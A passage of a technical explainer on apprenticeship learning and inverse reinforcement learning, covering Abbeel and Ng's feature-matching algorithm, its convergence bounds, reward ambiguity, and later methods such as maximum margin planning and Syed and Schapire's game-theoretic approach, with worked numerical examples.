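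Their version updates the mixing probabilities along with the running point, so it needs no quadratic program at the end either. It also limits α_i to between 0 and 1. With the true μ_E, α_i stays in this range automatically, but an estimate of μ_E from a few demonstrations may lie outside the reachable set. The unrestricted formula can then overshoot and produce a point that no mixture attains.

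### Why the loop ends

The running point μ̄ is at distance t from μ_E, and the new policy is the best one for weights that point from μ̄ to μ_E. The expert's policy is available, so the new policy scores at least as well as the expert under these weights. Its feature expectations therefore lie on or beyond the plane through μ_E that is perpendicular to the line from μ̄ to μ_E.

Now measure the new point from μ̄. It is some distance f forward along the line, with f at least t, and some distance s to the side. The side distance can't exceed D, the greatest possible distance between the feature expectations of two policies. The segment from μ̄ to the new point makes an angle θ with the line to μ_E, and the point on that segment closest to the expert is at distance t sin θ. Since sin θ = s/√(s² + f²), the ratio of the new distance to the old one is at most

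D/√(D² + t²).

This is always below 1, so every round makes progress. Each of the k feature totals lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so all the points fit into a cube with sides of that length, and D is at most its diagonal, √k/(1 − γ). As long as t is greater than ε, every round multiplies the distance by at most

√k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²).

The starting distance is also at most √k/(1 − γ). Working out how many such factors bring it down to ε gives Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds:

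n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) ).

The same bound applies to the max-margin method. Its closest mixture can combine all the policies on the list, so that mixture is at least as close to μ_E as any point on the segment in the proof.

Abbeel and Ng's printed lemma about a single round uses k/(1 − γ), although the cube's diagonal is only √k/(1 − γ). The lemma is correct but loose, and with 64 features it would make the bound on the number of rounds about 64 times as large. The proof of the final bound switches to √k without comment, and Ambainis and Lim's step-by-step version of the lemma uses √k from the start.

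The argument assumes that μ_E is reachable and that step 4 finds an optimal policy. If the estimate of μ_E lies outside the reachable set by more than ε, the distance never falls to ε and the loop runs forever, so a practical program needs a limit on the number of rounds. Abbeel and Ng's longer proof handles this case by showing convergence to a small ball around the estimate. An imperfect policy in step 4 causes problems late in the run. Suppose its value is up to ε_RL below the optimum for the weights μ_E − μ̄. The expert's value under those weights exceeds the running point's by t², so once t² is smaller than ε_RL, the new policy may not improve on the running point. Ambainis and Lim's bound therefore has ε² − ε_RL in place of ε².

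For the three roads with ε = 0.1, the calculation gives about 5,350 rounds, but the max-margin method needs only 3 and the projection method 25. Zahavy and colleagues used standard results on Frank–Wolfe to remove the logarithm, and with their constants the figure falls to 3,200. It still grows as 1/ε², and the projection method's actual number of rounds seems to grow at a similar rate. On the three roads, ten times the accuracy took about 140 times as many rounds.

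Frank–Wolfe converges much faster when the target lies inside the set, away from its edge. If an expert is optimal for some non-zero reward, its feature expectations lie on the edge, because no achievable feature expectations are further in the direction of that reward. The three-roads expert is on the edge between fast and slow, so the running point zigzags.

Zahavy and colleagues speed up the method with "away steps", another old idea from optimisation. Besides moving towards a new policy, the algorithm can move away from a bad one already in the mixture, such as the middle road, by reducing its probability. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), though the constant depends on the shape of the reachable set and can be large. By their formula, an accuracy of 0.01 on the three roads takes at most about 6,600 rounds, compared with 320,000 for the plain method. In their experiments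 on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, averaged over ten runs each, away steps got closer to the expert than the plain method did in the same number of rounds.

### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested both of their methods on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The agent could try to move in any of four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moved at random instead. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares, with one feature per region that was 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. Each region had a 90 per cent chance of a reward weight of 0, and otherwise got a random weight between 0 and 1. They discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. The expert followed an optimal policy, the discount factor was 0.99, and every square was equally likely as a starting point.

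The first test gave the learner the exact μ_E and measured the distance to it over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. The two methods converged at similar rates, with the projection method doing slightly better. This differs from the three-road example, probably because the grid expert has a single optimal policy, which the reinforcement learning step can find and add to the list, while no single road matches an expert who alternates between two.

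Both methods also brought the distance, rescaled by 1 − γ, below 0.04 within the 30 rounds, far fewer than the roughly 260,000 rounds the bound gives for a distance of 0.05. Much of the difference arises because the proof allows the 64 rescaled totals to lie anywhere in a unit cube, where two points can be 8 apart. The agent is always in exactly one region, so the totals add up to 1 and two policies can be at most √2 apart. Using √2 in the same proof reduces the bound to about 5,400 rounds, which is still a worst case.

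The second test varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000, and compared the learner with three simpler methods that copy the expert's actions:

- "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any square where it has seen the expert, and acts at random elsewhere.
- A stochastic policy uses the same action probabilities throughout each region, equal to the expert's frequencies there.
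- A majority-vote policy always takes the expert's most common action in the region.

Apprenticeship learning needed far fewer trajectories than the other methods to approach the expert's performance, and fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards. The two regional policies beat mimicry when there was little data, but they never reached the expert's level, however much data they had, because a rule that ignores where the agent is within a region can't steer it around there. Mimicry can reach the expert's level, but only with demonstrations that cover a large share of the 16,384 squares.

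The comparison favours apprenticeship learning in two ways. First, the learner had an exact model of the grid, so it could plan a route from a square that no demonstration had visited, while the copying methods used no model. Second, its score was the value of the best policy on its list, as measured by the true reward. In practice, an inspector would have to pick that policy without knowing the reward, or the learner would have to fall back on the mixture. The experiment still shows how many fewer demonstrations a learner needs if it has a good simulator and the right features, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that they were interested in the number of demonstrations, not the amount of computation.

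### Where the computing time goes

Syed and Schapire identify two computationally intensive steps in each round, finding an optimal policy and computing its feature expectations. The program for w is small by comparison, with only k unknowns, one constraint per policy on the list, and the length limit.

In a small MDP with known transitions, the evaluation step can take longer than finding the best policy. Value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, sweeps repeatedly over all the states. According to Syed and colleagues, the worst-case work per sweep is proportional to |S|²|A| when it searches for the best policy, and to k|S|² when it evaluates k features one after another. With four actions and 64 features, evaluation takes 16 times as much work per sweep. Their measurements fit this. A related algorithm with the same two steps took 14 seconds on a 24 by 24 grid with 64 regions and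 130 seconds with 576 regions, nine times as many. Most of the evaluation work can be avoided by calculating the policy's visit counts once and multiplying them by all the features.

Without a table of transitions, both steps need a simulator. Evaluating a policy means running it many times and averaging the results. In the variant that Zahavy and colleagues analyse for this case, the number of rollouts per round grows with the square of the round number. Finding the policy is usually harder than evaluating it, because the reinforcement learning algorithm has to discover by trial and error where the rewards are, and has to do so again in every round with a new reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this approach counter-intuitive, since it solves a hard problem repeatedly in order to solve the relatively easy one of imitating an expert. Step 4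 doesn't use the demonstrations, even though they already show which states a good policy visits.

The main practical complaint about the method's descendants is still that they alternate between updating the reward and the policy. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this alternation as a major bottleneck, especially in high-dimensional tasks, and a source of unstable training. Some newer methods take only one or a few steps of policy improvement per round instead of solving the whole problem, which reduces the computation per round but doesn't remove the loop.

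Quantum computers have helped little so far. In Ambainis and Lim's quantum version, the running time of each round grows only with the square root of the number of features and of the number of actions, but it grows much faster as the error ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1, ignoring all other factors, their bound for one round is about 10¹⁷ times larger than the one for an ordinary computer.

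## What the learned weights reveal about the expert's reward

In a second experiment, Abbeel and Ng tested whether their method could learn different driving styles. One of them drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, producing 1,200 samples per style. Five of the learner's 15 features recorded the car's position (one of three lanes, or off the road on either side), and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero meant a collision. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the loop for 30 rounds and picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

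The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, and otherwise preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane but swerved off the road to avoid other cars, while "right lane nasty" drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. The last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The table gives the weights that produced each chosen policy, for six of the 15 features.

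| Style | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

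Abbeel and Ng watched the learned policies and judged that each reproduced the driving style it was trained to imitate. The nasty driver spent 11.7 per cent of the time in collision, and the learned policy 13.3 per cent. Lane use matched less closely, with the driver in the middle lane 47 per cent of the time and the policy 32 per cent.

The learned weights also look sensible. Collisions have a negative weight for both nice drivers, a positive weight for both nasty drivers, and a weight near zero for the driver who ignored other cars. For the nice driver, the lane weights are in the right order, although the middle lane's is only 0.0001 higher than the left lane's. Abbeel and Ng couldn't check the weights further because they had no true reward to compare them with, and their guarantee applies only to the policies, not to the weights.

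Some of the weights make little sense as preferences. The middle-lane driver never left the middle lane, so the demonstration doesn't show which of the other positions is worse. Yet the right lane has a weight of −0.510 and the strip to the right of the road only −0.015, so a car that had to leave the middle lane would earn more reward by driving off the road on the right than by using the right lane.

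The reason is that, as on the three roads, the weights reflect only how the expert differs from the closest mixture so far. A negative weight on the right lane means that the mixture spends more time there than the expert does. Here the mixture must have spent about 33 times as long in the right lane as off the road on the right. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the shares of time add up to 1 for both the expert and the mixture, and the differences between them must add up to 0. The position weights in all five rows of the table do add up to 0, apart from rounding, which is consistent with this reading. It also implies that the weight on collisions is zero once the mixture collides exactly as often as the expert, however much the expert dislikes collisions.

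### Different rewards, same behaviour

A better rule for choosing the weights wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found goes beyond zero and constant rewards. Besides rescaling, potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

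γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel in pairs, since each step adds the discounted Φ of the new state and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy, unless one knows more about the MDP.

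On the two-lane road from before, suppose the reward is 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left, and γ = 0.9. If Φ is −10 for the right lane and 0 for the left, the shaped reward is 2 for staying in the right lane, 11 for leaving it, −9 for coming back and 0 for staying in the left lane. Keeping right is still optimal, even though leaving the right lane has the largest immediate reward. Keeping right earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20, while leaving for good earns 11 and leaving once and coming straight back earns 19.1. No recording of a driver who keeps right could therefore show which of the two rewards is the true one.

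The difference appears when a learner uses the reward with another discount factor. At γ = 0.8, keeping right is still best under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, keeping right earns 10 and leaving for good earns 11, so the learner leaves. The method could learn such a reward if it had a feature for each combination of lane and action, which Abbeel and Ng allow.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much an optimal policy leaves open, and they name Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as one that faces this ambiguity. Suppose the expert takes every optimal action with some probability. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state. A reward fits the expert if

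R(s, a) + γ E[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions the expert takes. In other words, one can choose the value of every state and the cost of every mistake at will, and then work out a reward that fits. Recorded trajectories leave even more open, because the expert doesn't visit every state. In the unvisited states the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there attractive. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features rules out many of these possibilities, but usually not all.

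The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if the aim is to find an optimal policy in the environment where the expert acted, because any reward that fits the expert's behavior will do. It matters more if the learner can't follow an optimal policy and must choose among the others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in every environment except those with one state and two actions, some rewards share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. For example, suppose a driver always takes the fast road out of the three described earlier. Weights of (1, 0) for time and safety make this the best choice, and so do weights of (0.55, 0.45). If the fast road closes, a learner with the first weights takes the middle road and one with the second takes the slow road.

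An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who doesn't. Skalse and Abate consider an expert who takes every action with nonzero probability and takes worse actions less often. With unlimited data, this expert's behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in that environment, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the expert thinks it is. But the learner has to know how the frequency of a mistake depends on how bad it is, and real people don't follow any such formula exactly.

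Changing the environment can remove the guarantee even then. Suppose an attempt to overtake succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt has the same average as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, so both lead to the same behaviour. On an icy road where one attempt in ten succeeds, the averages are 1 and 0.2. Skalse and Abate measure such differences with a STARC distance, which removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, scales the rest to a standard size, and compares the results. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and the maximum is 1. They prove that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, rewards that fit the same expert can be a distance of 1 apart.

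This result depends on rewards that vary with the next state. The rewards in Abbeel and Ng's method don't, and Skalse and Abate note that the theorem doesn't apply to such rewards. This exception helps only if the expert's true reward has the same form. The closed-road problem also remains, since both candidate rewards there were simple weighted sums.

### The reward as a classifier

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, interprets the weights differently in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post that compares the 2004 method with his own proposal. In his reading, step 2 of the loop trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and step 4 looks for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert. He prefers "classifier" to "reward function" because it is less loaded, and the term also fits the link to support vector machines. On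 this view the method is a form of direct imitation, and Christiano expects it to reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

A classifier needs only some feature that separates the expert's behavior from the learner's, whether or not the expert cares about that feature. This does no harm as long as the learner can match the expert on every feature. Christiano describes a case where it can't, a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner is unable to learn how. The classifier may then label any player who collects a star as human. A learner trained with that classifier tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human.

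Suppose the human averages 0.8 points per game and collects the star in half the games. The learner can either play for points, which averages 0.8 points and never collects the star, or chase the star, which collects it in 30 per cent of games and scores no points. If the loop starts from playing for points, the learner differs from the human only in how often it collects the star, so the next policy chases it. The mixture of the two policies closest to the human's feature expectations chases the star in 21 per cent of games and averages 0.64 points. If the human cares only about points, matching the human more closely has lost the learner a fifth of its points. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't apply here because the learner can't match the human's feature expectations.

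Christiano's remedy is for the human to change the demonstration. The human first inspects the classifier. If it is linear, this may only require reading its weights. The human then tries to score well without being recognised as human. In the example, the human stops collecting stars. The classifier trains again on the new games, and the process repeats until the learner can match the human's play.

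This takes more of the expert's time and can make the demonstrations harder to give. Christiano notes that the human and the machine may move through the game quite differently, which makes it hard for the human to play like the machine. He suggests letting the human direct a computer-controlled player with instructions such as "move to point X". If the star does matter to the human, the human also has to give it up so that the learner can copy the rest, and the demonstrations no longer show that the star was valuable.

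### Demonstrations chosen to teach

Experts can also change their demonstrations to reveal more about the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) treats learning as a game between a human, who knows the reward, and a robot, which doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach. Apprenticeship learning is the version of this game in which the human acts first while the robot watches, and the robot then acts alone.

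In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this kind of expert concludes that staples are clearly better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignores the robot does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

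Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with several areas of high and low reward. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then had to earn as much reward as it could from a random starting point. The robot used maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that people are more likely to choose a path the more reward it brings. One simulated human simply maximised reward. The other chose the path τ that maximises

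w · φ(τ) − η ‖μ_w − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the path, μ_w is what the robot would expect to see from somebody with weights w, and η sets how much teaching counts against reward. In the example they illustrate, the first human goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The second visits both good areas.

They ran both humans on 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features, and compared the robot's estimate with the true weights each time. Teaching beat ordinary demonstration on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviour the two rewards would produce. Each improvement was statistically significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately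 error-prone human. If the robot expects perfection, optimal behaviour is ambiguous because many different weights predict the same path.

This is good evidence that a demonstration can convey a reward much better than an expert's normal behaviour does. But the simulated teacher knew the true weights and the robot's learning method, and a human teacher usually knows neither in that form.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

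Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow the choice of rewards by combining demonstrators who are good at different things. Each demonstrator k comes with an upper limit, ε_k, on how far their performance falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible only if, for every k, no policy beats demonstrator k by more than ε_k under that reward. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it. If the limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward.

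The feasible set still contains the constant reward, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set with the widest gap between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline policy. This resembles the max-margin step with a single competing policy.

The experiments used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that carry a traveller from one square to another. In one test the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In a harder test each demonstrator knew only one portal. The score for a recovered reward was the gap, measured under that reward, between its best policy and the truly optimal policy, averaged over 20 random maps.

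| Test | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator was close to optimal. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most demonstrators walked past most of the portals.

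The shortfall measures only whether the right policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0. The rule for choosing among feasible rewards disfavors constant rewards, but the experiment didn't measure how far the recovered reward was from the true one. The method also requires the limits ε_k, which are rarely known in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

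They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32.3 per cent for maximum entropy IRL and 50 per cent for a constant reward. With all five demonstrators, it did so 75.2 per cent of the time. This test, too, used known correct answers rather than a known reward.

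### Recovering a language model's reward

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, did have a true reward for comparison. They trained small language models (135 to 410 million parameters) to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs of outputs per model family, each with one output from before training and one from after.

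The max-margin version requires the later output to score higher than the earlier one by a margin M, and gives any pair that falls short a penalty of max(0, M − difference). A new method, failure-aware IRL, adds a second component to the reward that trains only on "failures" and must meet a larger margin. It identifies failures from true toxicity labels or, without labels, as pairs whose scores are too close together or in the wrong order.

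The recovered rewards were useful for training. When Patel and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a 360-million-parameter model on them, its toxicity rate fell to about 6 per cent with failure-aware IRL and 9 per cent with standard IRL, compared with 4 per cent with the true reward.

The comparison with the true reward, on a 410-million-parameter model, is less favourable. In the table below, F1 measures how well the recovered reward works as a classifier, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows a version of the STARC distance that ranges from 0 to 2.

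| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures from true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' figures, the version without labels was the best classifier but the furthest from the true reward, although they write that it came closest. Only the versions that used true labels improved on the standard methods, and someone trying to discover an unknown reward wouldn't have those labels.

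Patel and colleagues prove that the larger margins shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward, which the proof doesn't guarantee. In some pairs, both outputs are harmless and their true rewards hardly differ, so demanding a wide margin there probably pushes the recovered reward away from the true one. A further test supports this. When few of the pairs contrasted a toxic output with a harmless one, failure-aware IRL did no better than the standard methods, and sometimes slightly worse.

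## Other rules for choosing the reward weights

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm requires the same margin over every earlier policy, whether that policy nearly matches the expert or performs far worse. Later methods still define the reward as a weighted sum of features but choose the weights differently. Besides affecting computing time, one rule lets the learner outperform the expert, and another lacks the original guarantee but lets the learner train on many maps at once.

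### A margin that grows with the mistake

Robots that drive outdoors often plan with a cost map, which assigns a cost to every square of ground, and take the path to the goal with the lowest total cost. Engineers typically set the costs by hand. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learn the costs from example paths instead. A cost is a negative reward, so the task is again to find weights w.

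Their method compares the demonstration with every other plan on the same map, and demands a wider margin over plans that differ more from it. The designer defines a loss L(π), which measures how far a plan π departs from the demonstration. A natural choice is the number of squares that π crosses and the demonstrator didn't, though Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing this count so that nearby paths were also acceptable. The weights should then satisfy

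w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π) + L(π) for every plan π.

A plan that strays by 2 squares has to score at least 2 less than the demonstration, and one that strays by 14 has to score at least 14 less. This rules out the zero reward.

Real demonstrations rarely allow weights that satisfy all these inequalities, so the method permits violations at a price. With n demonstrations, it minimises

c(w) = (1/n) Σ_i β_i ( max_π [w · μ_i(π) + L_i(π)] − w · μ_E,i ) + (λ/2) ‖w‖₂²,

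where β_i adjusts for the length of demonstration i and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The part in large brackets is a hinge loss. It is zero if the demonstration beats every other plan by the required margin, and otherwise equals the worst shortfall. (In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues squared it.) It is also never smaller than L_i for the plan the robot would actually follow, because that plan is the best one under w and so scores at least as well as the demonstration. Pushing the hinge loss down therefore pushes the robot's plan towards the demonstration.

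The maximum over all plans looks hard to compute, but the loss adds up square by square, just as the reward does. Adding each square's loss to its reward gives an ordinary planning problem, which a fast planner such as A* can solve. This is loss-augmented planning. In effect, it pays the planner extra for straying, so it finds the wrong path that most needs ruling out. Each round has three steps:

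1. On every map, find the best plan π_i for the loss-augmented reward.
2. Compute g = (1/n) Σ_i β_i (μ_i(π_i) − μ_E,i) + λw.
3. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.

The vector g is a subgradient, which takes the place of the gradient where a function has kinks. It contains the same difference between feature expectations that the projection method uses to set its weights, but here w builds up over many small steps.

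Suppose a demonstration follows a road for 20 squares. A shortcut uses 12 of those squares and 2 squares of grass, and a straight line crosses 14 squares of grass. Their losses are 2 and 14. The weights start at zero, so the loss-augmented planner takes the straight line. The subgradient is −20 for road and 14 for grass, and a step of 0.1 gives weights of 2 and −1.4. A shortest-path planner can't handle positive rewards, so the algorithm resets the road weight to 0. After this single step, the demonstration scores highest even with the losses included, at 0 compared with −0.8 for the shortcut and −5.6 for the straight line.

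With a small constant step size, the weights converge quickly to a region around the best ones. With a step size that shrinks over time, they converge to the best weights, but more slowly. The method can also take planning problems one at a time and correct the weights after each. If some weights w* meet every margin, Ratliff and colleagues show that the total loss over n problems is at most ‖w*‖₂ √(n(1 + ln n)). The average loss per problem therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the bound doesn't grow with the size of the maps.

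The demonstrations can have different maps, starts and goals, and share only the weights. This method looks for weights that also work on maps with no demonstration, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's totals in one MDP.

In the first test, Ratliff and colleagues took the features from a satellite image sorted into five colour classes. They trained the learner once on a path that followed a road, and once on a path over the same ground that stayed hidden among trees. From each single example, the learner produced a cost map for a different region, where the planner followed the roads or kept to the trees, as demonstrated. A second test used laser readings from a helicopter. In a region held out from training, the learned paths often matched the demonstrator's closely, and those that didn't still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

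They compared this with a classifier that predicted the next square directly, using the same features plus the distance and direction to the goal. The classifier was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths were poor. If the errors were independent, even 85 per cent accuracy would give a 4 per cent chance of 20 correct moves in a row. A wrong move can also lead to ground where the classifier does worse. A planner chooses all the moves together, so a small error in the costs may not change the path.

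Labelling the costs by hand didn't work well either. A trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost, and had the advantage of having seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning had learned. The resulting map looked right, but the paths it produced were much worse. These comparisons cover only a few stretches of terrain, but they suggest that one should judge a cost map by its paths rather than by how sensible it looks.

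Ratliff and colleagues also criticise feature matching. They compare it to a generative model, which has to describe how the data arose, and their own method to a discriminative one, which only has to predict the right output. In their view, matching suits an expert who acts nearly optimally in an MDP and whose feature expectations the learner can reach. They argue that these assumptions are strong because a learner who matches the expert does nearly as well as the expert under every weighted-sum reward.

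The criticism is only partly right. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require a good expert, since the matching inequality holds for any expert. It does require that the learner can match the expert's feature expectations, which fails in cases like Christiano's video game. But doing well under every reward at once protects a learner that doesn't know the reward. Maximum margin planning chooses one set of weights and follows the best plan for them. A learner trained this way on the three-roads expert, who takes the fast road 70 per cent of the time, would normally take one road every day. If that is the fast road, the learner's total for safety is 0 and the expert's is 0.6.

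### The adversary chooses the weights

Syed and Schapire wanted to keep the protection but stop copying the expert's faults. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy or a mixture of policies, and an adversary picks the weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert:

v* = max_π min_w [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E].

The adversary's weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1. Abbeel and Ng allow weights of either sign, so their method doesn't assume whether more of a feature is good or bad. Here the designer has to know which it is, and must enter a harmful feature, such as the number of collisions, with a minus sign.

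The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever player moves first. If the adversary chose the weights first, the learner could respond with the best policy for those weights, which scores at least as well as the expert. The value can be positive because a policy that has more of every good feature than the expert is better whatever the weights are.

Suppose a fourth road opens in the three-roads example, with features of 0.9 for time saved and 0.6 for safety. A driver who always takes it has μ = (1.8, 1.2). The expert keeps to the old habit, with μ_E = (1.4, 0.6). The new road is ahead by 0.4 on time and 0.6 on safety, so always taking it guarantees a gain of 0.4. The learner can do slightly better by trading some safety for time. If it takes the fast road with probability p and the new road otherwise, its lead is

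- 0.4 + 0.2p on time, and
- 0.6 − 1.2p on safety.

The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/7, where they are equal. The learner then gains 3/7, or about 0.43, under every allowed choice of weights. The adversary's best reply is to put a weight of 6/7 on time and 1/7 on safety, which gives the fast road and the new road the same score.

On the same roads, the max-margin loop finds the new road in its second round and stops in the third, because it can now match the expert exactly. The matching mixture takes the middle road 47 per cent of the time, the fast road 34 per cent and the new road 19 per cent. The learner needs the middle road to match the expert rather than outperform it, even though that road is worse than the new one in both respects. A person inspecting the list of policies could still pick the new road.

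To solve the game, Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm. The weights start out equal, and each of the T rounds goes as follows:

1. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Find an optimal policy for them and compute its feature expectations μ_t.
3. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β^x(i), where x(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ_t(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

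Since β is below 1, a feature loses more weight the further the learner is ahead of the expert on it. The output is a mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability, so the method needs no quadratic program. In the four-road example, the learner starts with the new road. The learner's lead over the expert is larger on safety than on time, so safety loses weight faster. Once time weighs more than six times as much as safety, the fast road is best, the learner falls behind on safety, and safety regains weight. In the long run, the algorithm picks the new road six times as often as the fast one.

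The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. With 64 features, and ignoring constants, that is 64 times fewer rounds. Zahavy and colleagues' later analysis of the projection method removes the logarithm from its bound, but with 64 features that bound is still about 15 times larger than ln k. Each round takes about as much computation as before.

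In Syd and Schapire's driving simulator, the features were speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. One expert drove at top speed and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions a second. The game-playing learner drove just as fast but had only 0.5. It couldn't slow down to avoid the rest, because the adversary might put all the weight on speed. A second expert drove slowly and hit cars on purpose. It had no influence on the learner, which drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road, exactly as it did with no expert (μ_E set to zero).

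If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. Syed's (2010) *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* proves that the learner must then match the expert exactly on that feature. On the four roads, not knowing whether safety is good reduces the guaranteed gain to 0, since any difference in safety could count against the learner. The learner could still split its trips between the fast and new roads, for totals of 1.9 for time and 0.6 for safety. This beats the expert on time and matches it on safety, but the game's objective doesn't count the improvement.

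The solution also depends on the units, as Syed points out. If the designer records time saved on a scale half as large, the best mixture on the four roads takes the fast road 31 per cent of the time instead of 14. Neither scale is wrong, but taking the worst case over weights that add up to 1 treats one unit of each feature as comparable. The designer therefore still has to decide how to scale the features, which is the kind of decision that learning from an expert was supposed to avoid.

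For an MDP with known transitions, a single linear program solves the same game. Its unknowns are the guaranteed gain y and the discounted visit counts x(s, a) from the earlier conversion of mixtures into single policies:

maximise y subject to y ≤ Σ_{s,a} φ_i(s) x(s, a) − μ_E(i) for every feature i,

with x(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σ_a x(s, a) = D(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a).

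The last line requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. In each state, the policy takes each action with probability proportional to x(s, a), so no mixture of policies is needed. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 regions, Syed found that this method took 11 seconds to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value, while the multiplicative-weights algorithm took 2,321 seconds.

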